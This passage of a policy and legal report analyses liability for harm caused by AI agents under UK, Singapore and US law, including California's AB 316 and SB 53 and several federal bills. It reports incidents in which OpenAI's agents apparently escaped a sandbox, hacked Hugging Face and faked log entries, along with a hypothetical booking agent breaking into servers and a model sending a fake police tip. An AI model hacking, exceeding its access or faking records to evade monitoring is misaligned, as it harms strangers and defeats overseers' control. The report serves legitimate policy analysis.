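(p₀ − p₁) / p₀

English and Singapore courts decide civil cases on the balance of probabilities, so Z must show that the step would have prevented more than half of the break-ins. Suppose the agent breaks in 40 times in 1,000 runs without the step. If the step reduces that to 10, it prevents 75 per cent of the break-ins, and Z can say that it would probably have prevented this one. If the step reduces it only to 30, it prevents 25 per cent and Z's claim fails, even though the step would have been worth having. The calculation assumes that the step never causes a break-in that would not otherwise have happened.

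The experiment needs the same version of the model and the same settings. If Y has replaced the model and kept no copy, the result may be little evidence of what happened on Alice's night. English courts can help a claimant in this position through what lawyers call claimant benevolence. In *Keefe v Isle of Man Steam Packet* (2010), a seaman claimed that noise on board had damaged his hearing. His employer had failed to measure the noise. The Court of Appeal held that when a defendant's breach has made proof difficult, a judge should view the claimant's evidence generously and the defendant's critically. Mandagere reports that the Taskforce would consider the same approach if a developer should have recorded an AI system's inputs but did not.

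A different problem arises if Y and the model's developer were both careless. Suppose it would have taken both better training by the developer and an approval step by Y to prevent the attack. Each can then truthfully say that its own precaution alone would not have prevented it. English courts can sometimes hold both liable because each made a "material contribution" to the damage. The Taskforce sees no reason in principle to treat AI differently.

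Bishop and Richards-Gaskin give the example of two plants, one run by people and one using AI, that carelessly discharge equal amounts of waste and together push a river's pollution over a threshold. The example is more useful with three plants. If the river can absorb 7 tonnes and each plant discharges 4, no plant could cause the damage alone, and removing any one would still leave 8 tonnes, so all three would escape liability under the ordinary "but for" test.

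The Taskforce also mentions *Fairchild v Glenhaven* (2002), in which workers developed cancer after several employers had exposed them to asbestos. Scientists could not show whose asbestos was responsible, so the House of Lords held that it was enough to prove each employer had materially increased the risk. Courts have not applied this exception outside personal injury, so Z could not count on it.

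The two documents differ most in tone on causation. Some members of Singapore's group thought a claimant would find it nearly impossible to identify what had gone wrong in a machine-learning system, because the fault might lie in the amount, variety or labelling of its training data. Others thought courts could manage, as they do with other technical evidence. The Taskforce is closer to the second view. An expert does not have to find the fault in the training data to show that an approval step would have prevented the harm. The harder problem for the strangers may be getting access to the model and paying for the expert.

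### An act nobody expected

A court could still decide that the loss was too remote. Singapore's group thought it arguable that hacking a cloud provider was an "abnormal and disproportionate escalation" for an agent that makes everyday bookings. As with OpenAI's agents, the outcome depends largely on whether the court describes the harm broadly, as damage from unauthorised access, or narrowly, as a break-in to obtain a place in a class.

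The Taskforce takes a firmer starting position. Freshfields' *UKJT legal statement on liability for AI harms* (2026) quotes its view that a developer or deployer is "highly likely" to be liable for harm from an AI system's autonomous acts, "unless acts of the kind in question were unforeseeable". This exception depends on whether the kind of *act* was foreseeable, whereas the usual test of remoteness depends on the kind of *harm*. The difference could matter to Z, because a booking agent can foreseeably cause financial loss in many ordinary ways, such as by making duplicate bookings, but hacking is a much less ordinary act.

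The Taskforce looks at the act because an independent decision can break the chain of causation between a defendant's carelessness and the harm. Mandagere reports that the Taskforce compares AI agents with children, whose deliberate acts usually do not break the chain because children have limited autonomy. If someone leaves a box of matches with a six-year-old, the child's decision to strike one does not excuse that person. The comparison helps Z, but it weakens as agents become more capable. A&O Shearman reports the Taskforce's concession that courts may struggle to hold AI providers liable at higher levels of autonomy unless the law develops.

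The strangers have to deal with a second independent decision, because thieves chose to misuse their data. The Taskforce thinks a criminal's choice generally breaks the chain of causation. But exposed personal data attracts identity thieves, and courts are less willing to excuse a defendant when the crime is exactly what a precaution should have prevented.

### When everyone has been careful

Singapore's group was troubled that the developer, Y and Alice might all have taken reasonable care and the break-in could still have happened. The developer might have trained the model to obey the law, Y might have tested it thoroughly, and Alice might have told it to ask. Z and the strangers would then have no negligence claim against anyone.

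Testing cannot rule this out. If an agent passes n independent tests without a failure, the highest failure rate that is still reasonably consistent with the result, at the usual 95 per cent confidence, is about

3 / n

Suppose Y removes the document in 3,000 tests and the agent never breaks in. The true rate of break-ins could still be as high as 1 in 1,000. If a million users each run into an unavailable document once a year, that would allow up to 1,000 break-ins a year. Y would need about 3 million tests without a break-in to lower that limit to one a year. Y would have to repeat the tests when the model changed, and they would cover only one of the many obstacles an agent can meet.

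English law has the same gap. Clyde & Co describes a clinician who reasonably relies on an AI tool that turns out to be wrong. The patient's claim against the clinician fails because the clinician was not negligent. If the patient was treated in hospital, the hospital may still have to pay for a fault in the tool because its duty is non-delegable. Z and the strangers have no equivalent claim. For cases outside such exceptions, Freshfields quotes the Taskforce's answer that, without fault, "the risk of harm lies where it falls".

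Singapore's group did not agree on an answer. Some members argued that everyone now knows agents do unexpected things, so a company that sells one has accepted the risk. Others worried that this would leave liability without a clear limit. The members also disagreed about strict liability.

Since the attack on Hugging Face, a careful company in Y's position would test whether its agent might break into a computer. Even if Y ran those tests and added the safeguards other careful companies use, victims of the agent's next unexpected act could still go uncompensated. The group suggested considering whether the companies and users who benefit from agents also bear a fair share of the risk. Y gained a customer and Alice may have got a place in the class, while the strangers gained nothing and bore the losses from the identity theft.

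## American laws and bills on harm done by AI agents

Since January 1, 2026, California law has barred the defense that an AI agent acted on its own. Company Y could not have used this defense if Alice's agent had broken into a cloud provider's servers in California, but the victims would still have had to prove negligence. Members of Congress have proposed further measures, including a draft bill under which a developer would have to pay damages even if it had taken reasonable care.

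| Measure | Whom it binds | What someone must prove | Result | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AB 316 (California) | Anyone who developed, modified or used the AI | Whatever the underlying claim already requires | The usual damages | In force |
| SB 53 (California) | Developers of the most powerful models | A breach of a duty to publish, report or tell the truth | Penalties paid to the state | In force |
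| Stop Rogue AI Act | Federal agencies and contractors | Failure to meet the agency's or contract's requirements | No new claim for victims | Introduced |
| AI Kill Switch Act | The largest developers | A missing control or a disobeyed order | Daily penalties | Introduced |
| AI Agent Accountability Act | Developers and operators of agents | For developers, missing safeguards and actual or expected knowledge of hacking ability | Criminal and civil liability | Introduced |
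| AI LEAD Act | Developers and some deployers | Carelessness, a broken promise or a defect | Damages, court orders and penalties | Introduced |
| CLAIM Act | Developers | Harm by the agent, but not carelessness | Damages | Discussion draft |

Congress had passed none of the five federal measures by early December 2026. Bills that have not passed when the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, will lapse, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them.

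### The defence that California removed

California's AB 316 added *Civil Code section 1714.46* (California Legislature), which bars defendants who developed, modified or used AI from arguing that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". The Assembly gave the bill final approval by 78 votes to 0, according to LegiScan's *CA AB316* (2025).

The claimant still has to prove liability under ordinary law. A California Legislature analysis of the bill cites the state's general rule that people are responsible for injuries they cause through a lack of ordinary care. AB 316 does not create strict liability, as the law firm Baker Botts explains in *California Eliminates the "Autonomous AI" Defense*, and defendants can still present evidence about causation, foreseeability and other people's fault.

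A company therefore cannot argue "our agent did this by itself", but it can argue "nobody could have expected an agent to do this". The two arguments may rest on nearly the same facts, but the second makes the company's knowledge relevant, so the claimant can answer with test results and reports of earlier incidents. OpenAI would have trouble with the second argument because its agents had already reached the internet in May. Baker Botts thinks the first argument was always doubtful, which suggests that AB 316 changed the law only slightly.

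Deployers may notice the change more. A travel agency that knows little about the model inside its booking assistant can blame the assistant's supplier, but not the assistant itself. In California, each careless defendant can owe the victim's full financial loss, so the agency might have to pay all of it and then try to recover a share from the supplier. Baker Botts suggests that companies review their supplier contracts and keep records of testing, monitoring and human oversight.

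The Future of Life Institute (2026), a nonprofit concerned with risks from advanced AI, has drafted a model bill with a similar rule. The bill would also cancel contracts that shift a leading developer's liability to other businesses.

### Why OpenAI did not have to report the attack

SB 53 also took effect on January 1, 2026. It requires large developers to publish their safety plans, and the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #63* lists further duties. Developers must assess catastrophic risks from their own internal use of models, send those assessments to the state every three months, and not lie about such risks. They have 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation, but SB 53 creates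 no new liability for harm, according to a California Senate press release.

The attack on Hugging Face did not trigger the 15-day duty, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. An analysis by the California Assembly (2025) lists four kinds of critical safety incident:

- Someone accesses, alters or steals a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), and a person dies or suffers injury.
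- A catastrophic risk causes harm.
- The developer loses control of a model, and a person dies or suffers injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring.

The attack injured nobody. It was also far below the law's threshold for a catastrophic risk, which is more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. The remaining criterion is deception. The agents did fake log entries, but KQED reports that the law excludes the kind of safety test OpenAI was running.

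The law excludes deception during a test designed to elicit deception. ExploitGym was designed to measure hacking, which weakens OpenAI's position. California could argue that the exclusion did not apply, but it would also have to show that the deception revealed a materially greater catastrophic risk.

The definition depends mostly on how much harm results, so an escape that hurts nobody can go unreported even if it exposes the same weakness as a fatal one. American aviation authorities, by contrast, collect reports of near misses to learn from them before a crash. Reports under SB 53 also go to the state rather than the public, so a report might not have warned Hugging Face.

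Federal proposals differ on whether reporting would be mandatory. The Great American AI Act, a discussion draft from June, would require large developers to report safety incidents to federal and state regulators and submit to outside audits, according to *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office. Davis Wright Tremaine describes a voluntary reporting system in the Secure AI Development Act, which Senator Mark Warner proposed alongside the AI AGENT Act.

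*California SB 53* (California Legislature, 2025) may still help a claimant indirectly. It states that safety depends partly on developers "taking due care" in proportion to foreseeable risks. That statement gives nobody a right to sue, but a lawyer could cite it to argue that a developer testing a hacking agent needs stronger precautions than one testing a recipe assistant.

### Inventories and off switches

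Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced the Stop Rogue AI Act in September 2026. It would direct NIST to write standards for organisations that run agents. According to *Gottheimer Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Stop Rogue AI Agents* (Office of Rep. Josh Gottheimer, 2026), an organisation would keep a continuous inventory of its agents, verify who built and operates each one, monitor them in real time, and be able to revoke their access at any moment.

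Axios' *New bill cracks down on AI agents after Hugging Face breach* reports that NIST would have a year to write the standards, which would also cover tamper-proof logs. The standards would be voluntary for most organisations, but federal contractors and agencies would have to build the safeguards into how they buy and use agents.

An inventory that listed each agent's access might have helped PocketOS find its dangerous token. It would have helped Hugging Face less, because an intruder would not register its agent, so the company would have had to rely on monitoring. The bill's supporters include network and security companies such as Palo Alto Networks and Infoblox, which could profit from rules that require more of what they sell.

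The AI Kill Switch Act concerns developers. Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced it in July, days after OpenAI disclosed the attack. According to *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026), it would generally cover systems developed with more than $100 million of computing power, at companies that earn at least $500 million a year from them. Those companies would have to be able to stop a model, cut off users and shut down the whole system. The Department of Homeland Security could order anything from slowing a model to shutting it down completely.

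A company could owe up to $2 million a day for a violation and $20 million a day for ignoring an emergency shutdown order. The smallest covered company earns about $1.4 million a day from its systems, so either penalty could exceed its income. A company earning $20 billion a year, or about $55 million a day, could keep a model running at a profit while paying the larger penalty.

A shutdown order would not have protected Hugging Face, because OpenAI did not connect the attack to its own agents until about a week after the attack ended. Developers also cannot switch off copies of a model that other people have downloaded.

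The bill's duty to preserve records could matter more to victims. Companies would have to keep model weights and operating data for investigators after certain incidents. Experts would need the weights to run the simulations that the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce suggests. A victim might still need a court order to use the preserved evidence.

### A hacking law that requires intent

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main federal law against hacking, mostly punishes people who intentionally access a computer without permission. Even its offence of recklessly causing damage requires intentional unauthorised access. Johnson (2026), in *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks*, explains that prosecutors must be ready to prove the defendant knew the facts that made the access unauthorised.

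Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, told a Senate hearing that the reports on OpenAI's agents would read like an indictment if "OpenAI employee" replaced "AI agent". But no employee told the agents to attack Hugging Face. Leonard Bailey, who once led a Justice Department cybersecurity unit, said he would not base a charge on the current statute. Elimu Kajunju, a privacy and AI lawyer, replied that after several such incidents a company can no longer say it did not know what its agents could do.

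Kajunju's argument only partly succeeds. A company that knows its agents sometimes break into computers knows of a risk, and criminal law usually treats ignoring a known risk as recklessness, a lower level of fault than intending a particular break-in.

Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy want to amend the CFAA to cover these cases. Their AI Agent Accountability Act would make both operators and developers criminally and civilly liable for hacking incidents (Graham, 2026, *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*). According to a Taiwanese news story (葉, 2026, *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊*), a developer would be liable if it knew, or should have known, that its agent could hack and failed to put reasonable safeguards against hacking in place, and federal and state attorneys general could bring cases. Operators would be liable for reckless deployment, according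 to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026).

OpenAI was measuring its models' hacking ability, so it could not deny knowing about that ability. The outcome of a case over the July attack would depend on whether the company's sandbox and monitoring were reasonable safeguards.

The phrase "should have known" describes carelessness, which criminal law seldom punishes by itself. Murphy has said executives could face prison, according to 葉. Prison would be harsh when nobody has settled which safeguards are reasonable. A prosecutor would also have to prove the case beyond reasonable doubt.

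The civil half of the bill is easier to defend. The CFAA already lets some victims sue and counts the cost of investigating and repairing a break-in as a loss. Hugging Face would therefore avoid the usual limits on negligence claims for purely financial loss. But the CFAA currently excludes civil claims for negligently designed software, so the bill would have to override that exclusion.

It would do little for the other victims. PocketOS's agent used the company's own token, which may not count as hacking, and nobody hacked Scott Shambaugh or Sebastian Heyneman.

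### Treating an AI system as a product

The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Dick Durbin introduced in September 2025, would classify AI systems as products. Hawley compares AI to a toy car that breaks and injures a child (Office of Sen. Josh Hawley, *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims*, 2025). The *AI LEAD Act* (U.S. Senate) would give a claimant four ways to sue a developer. Each also requires proof that the fault caused the harm.

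| Claim | What the claimant must show |
|---|---|
| Careless design | A reasonable alternative design would have reduced a foreseeable risk, unless the actual design was manifestly unreasonable |
| Inadequate warning | The developer knew of the risk or should have foreseen it, and a reasonable warning would have reduced it |
| Broken promise | The system did not match a specific claim the developer made |
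| Dangerous defect | The system was defective and unreasonably dangerous when the developer sold or distributed it |

The last claim, strict liability, can succeed even if the developer took "all possible care", but the claimant still has to prove a defect.

Two of the bill's definitions suit AI agents well. A system's "design" includes unexpected skills and behaviours that appear in it, so a developer could not say that an ability to find passwords was never part of the design. "Harm" includes financial and reputational injury, so Heyneman and Shambaugh could at least argue that they had suffered a kind of harm the bill covers. The EU's product rules do not cover either kind of injury on its own.

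The Drug & Device Law Blog (2025) notes that the bill has no separate claim for manufacturing defects. Such a claim lets a customer recover damages for one defective bottle even if the factory's other bottles are sound. An agent that behaves well a thousand times and then deletes someone's photographs resembles that bottle, even though every copy of the program is the same. Without this claim, the victim would have to describe a single bad run as a defect in the whole product. A court could infer a defect from the kind of incident that defects ordinarily cause, but the bill provides for this inference under the careless-design claim, not under strict liability.

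Hugging Face would have two further obstacles under the bill. Strict liability depends on the system's condition "at the time of sale or distribution", and most of the agents in the attack ran on a research model that OpenAI never released. The bill also lists individuals and attorneys general, but not companies, among those who can sue, although its headings refer to liability for harm to a "business or consumer".

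A deployer would be liable as if it were the developer only if it substantially modified the system or intentionally misused it, or if the developer was insolvent or beyond the court's reach. In those last two cases, the deployer could claim the money back from the developer, but would recover little if the developer was bankrupt. Holding the deployer liable in these cases protects victims, but a small business could have to pay for a defect it had no means of finding.

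The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Aligning Incentives for Leadership, Excellence, and Advancement in Development (AI LEAD) Act* would bar developers from using contracts to limit their liability unreasonably. Claimants would have four years to sue from when they discovered, or should have discovered, the harm and its cause. They could seek damages, court orders and legal costs, and the US attorney general could also seek civil penalties. The bill would apply to harm that happened before it passed, provided the lawsuit began afterwards.

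### The case for liability despite reasonable care

On October 7, 2026, Representative Lori Trahan released a discussion draft of the Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct (CLAIM) Act, Targeted News Service reported. Wu (2026) writes in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* that the bill would make it easier for third parties to sue developers. Stanciuc (2026) writes in *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* that it would hold developers responsible for harm even if they took reasonable care.

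This would help victims in cases like Alice's, where everyone involved might have been careful. Victims also would not have to prove what a careful company would have done, though they would still have to prove that the agent caused the harm.

An employer normally has to pay for an employee's wrongs at work, but this vicarious liability does not extend to an AI agent's acts. Gabriel Weil argues that this gap is hard to justify. Stanciuc reports Weil's warning that an agent might do something that would be a crime if a human did it, without anyone being legally responsible.

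Strict liability also affects how much a company uses its agents. Suppose a provider earns $1 per task, and each task causes an average of $1.50 in harm to strangers despite reasonable precautions. Under negligence law, the careful provider keeps its $1, so it has an incentive to run a million tasks even though strangers would lose $1.5 million. Under strict liability, it would have to pay for that harm, so it would raise the price, make the agent safer, or stop selling it for the riskiest tasks. It could continue if users were willing to pay at least 50 cents more per task.

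### The case against

Critics worry first about how much developers could have to pay for harm. A developer's model may run in thousands of products. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) notes that responsibility can be split among a model's maker, a cloud provider, the company that adapts the agent, and the user. The Fulcrum summarises a federal policy framework that opposes open-ended liability and would not hold developers responsible for other people's misuse of their tools.

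Another objection is that strict liability rewards careful companies less. Suppose a company's agents cause $10,000 of harm a year on average, and a $5,000 precaution would reduce that to $4,000. The precaution is worthwhile because it prevents $6,000 of harm.

| Rule | Yearly cost with the precaution | Yearly cost without it | Saving from being careful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negligence, if every victim can prove carelessness | $5,000 | $10,000 | $5,000 |
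| Negligence, if victims recover 40% of the losses | $5,000 | $4,000 | −$1,000 |
| Strict liability, if every victim is paid | $9,000 | $10,000 | $1,000 |

The objection is correct if victims can easily prove carelessness. Under strict liability, the precaution still saves the company money, but only $1,000 after its cost, so a company that slightly underestimated the benefit might skip it. If carelessness is hard to prove, as it often is with AI agents, the precaution can cost the company more than it saves under negligence law. The comparison therefore depends on how well victims can prove their claims, and better logs would strengthen the case for keeping negligence.

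Users might also become less careful. If the developer always pays for the harm, a company has less reason to be cautious about giving an agent its bank password. The law can reduce this problem by making careless deployers pay part of the damages.

Strict liability could slow the adoption of agents that are safer than people. Suppose an agent makes two harmful mistakes in 10,000 bookings and a human clerk makes five. If the clerk wasn't careless, the travel agency pays nothing for the clerk's mistakes. If the agent's developer has to pay for the agent's mistakes and charges more for the agent as a result, the agency may keep the clerk, and customers would suffer more mistakes. This objection is strongest for ordinary errors and much weaker for break-ins, which a clerk would rarely attempt.

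### Caps, presumptions and insurance

Limiting strict liability to acts for which a human employee would be liable would partly address the worry about open-ended exposure. Strict liability would then cover a break-in, for example, but not an unlucky booking. In a related proposal, LawAI, a think tank on law and AI, recommends that Congress ensure the law assigns liability to a responsible person or company when a model acts without human oversight.

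A second model bill from the Future of Life Institute (2026) would limit strict liability to catastrophic harm. Victims would not have to prove a defect, and all the leading developers in the chain would share liability. Deployers and users would be exempt, leaving them less reason to be careful. Limiting the rule to catastrophes would protect developers from thousands of small claims, but the rule would not have helped any of the victims of this year's incidents.

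A cap on liability lets small claims go ahead, but victims of the largest disasters may not receive everything they lost. The United States has combined a cap with insurance for nuclear power since the Price-Anderson Act of 1957. Operators must carry insurance and share the cost of a larger accident, and the law limits their total liability. Without insurance, strict liability may do little for victims of a catastrophe because an AI developer could go bankrupt before paying most of them.

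Insurers would also give companies a reason to be careful if they charged less for agents with narrow access and good logs. But insurers need records of past losses to set prices, and nobody has counted how many agents run without incident. Customers who share a model could also all lose money at once. Suppose 10,000 customers each have a 0.1 per cent yearly chance of losing $50,000. If their losses are independent, an insurer can expect about ten claims a year, worth $500,000. If the losses would instead all come from one faulty model update, the yearly average is the same, but the insurer owes $500 million in the year it happens. It would need a large reserve, a cap on its cover, or help from other insurers.

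Legislators could instead keep the negligence rule but shift the burden of proof. If a company failed to keep its agent's logs, a court might presume the company was careless and let it rebut this with other evidence. This resembles the EU's product rules and would solve much of the problem of proving carelessness. It would not help an injured person when the company could show that it had been careful.

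Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Stick the Carrot and the Net* (2025) describes two options besides ordinary liability. A legislature could offer companies immunity in return for audits and disclosure, or set up a fund that compensates victims regardless of fault. Immunity encourages companies to be open, but on its own it leaves victims to bear the loss, which a fund would cover. An American programme already uses a tax on each dose of certain vaccines to compensate people injured by them, and a small charge on agents' tasks could work similarly. Americans for Responsible Innovation favours combining liability, immunity and a fund.

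### The administration's position

The Trump administration prefers existing liability law to new safety rules. *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, think liability law would work better. President Trump has said the Justice Department should intervene if models get out of hand. The FTC chairman has refused to treat agents as independent actors, which is consistent with AB 316.

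Bessent told Congress that safety is best assured when "the creators are liable for what they build and generate". Taken literally, that is strict liability, which American law rarely imposes on software. Existing law offers several routes to accountability, and Ohm told the Senate that the common law can adapt to AI. He also named the federal ban on unfair and deceptive practices, but only the FTC can enforce it, so victims cannot sue under it. Ohm also recommended strict liability for developers, according to Roll Call. If lawmakers rely on existing law alone, courts will have to decide who owes what care through a series of expensive cases.

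The Trump America AI Act, a Senate discussion draft, would establish a duty of care by statute, requiring developers and deployers to prevent foreseeable harm, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* (2026). The draft goes further than the Trump administration, which prefers to rely on existing law.

On September 29, AI executives signed a White House commitment to safety values that Trump called "morally binding". Ten days later, the administration's new Super Intelligence Force told companies to disclose incidents involving their models "immediately" and to remedy any harm. Stanciuc reports that this came after Anthropic disclosed that its models had sent a fake tip to the police during testing. The task force warned that it would not tolerate delay, but Eastland notes that it did not specify the consequences.

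A developer that reported a critical incident to California after ten days would meet SB 53's deadline but might still be too slow for the task force, whose statement says "immediately". The statement is weak as a legal duty because a company could dispute what that word means and what counts as an incident. It may be more useful to a claimant as evidence. If a developer learned that its agents had copied a stranger's passwords but waited two weeks to warn that person, the statement would help show that a reasonable company would have acted sooner.
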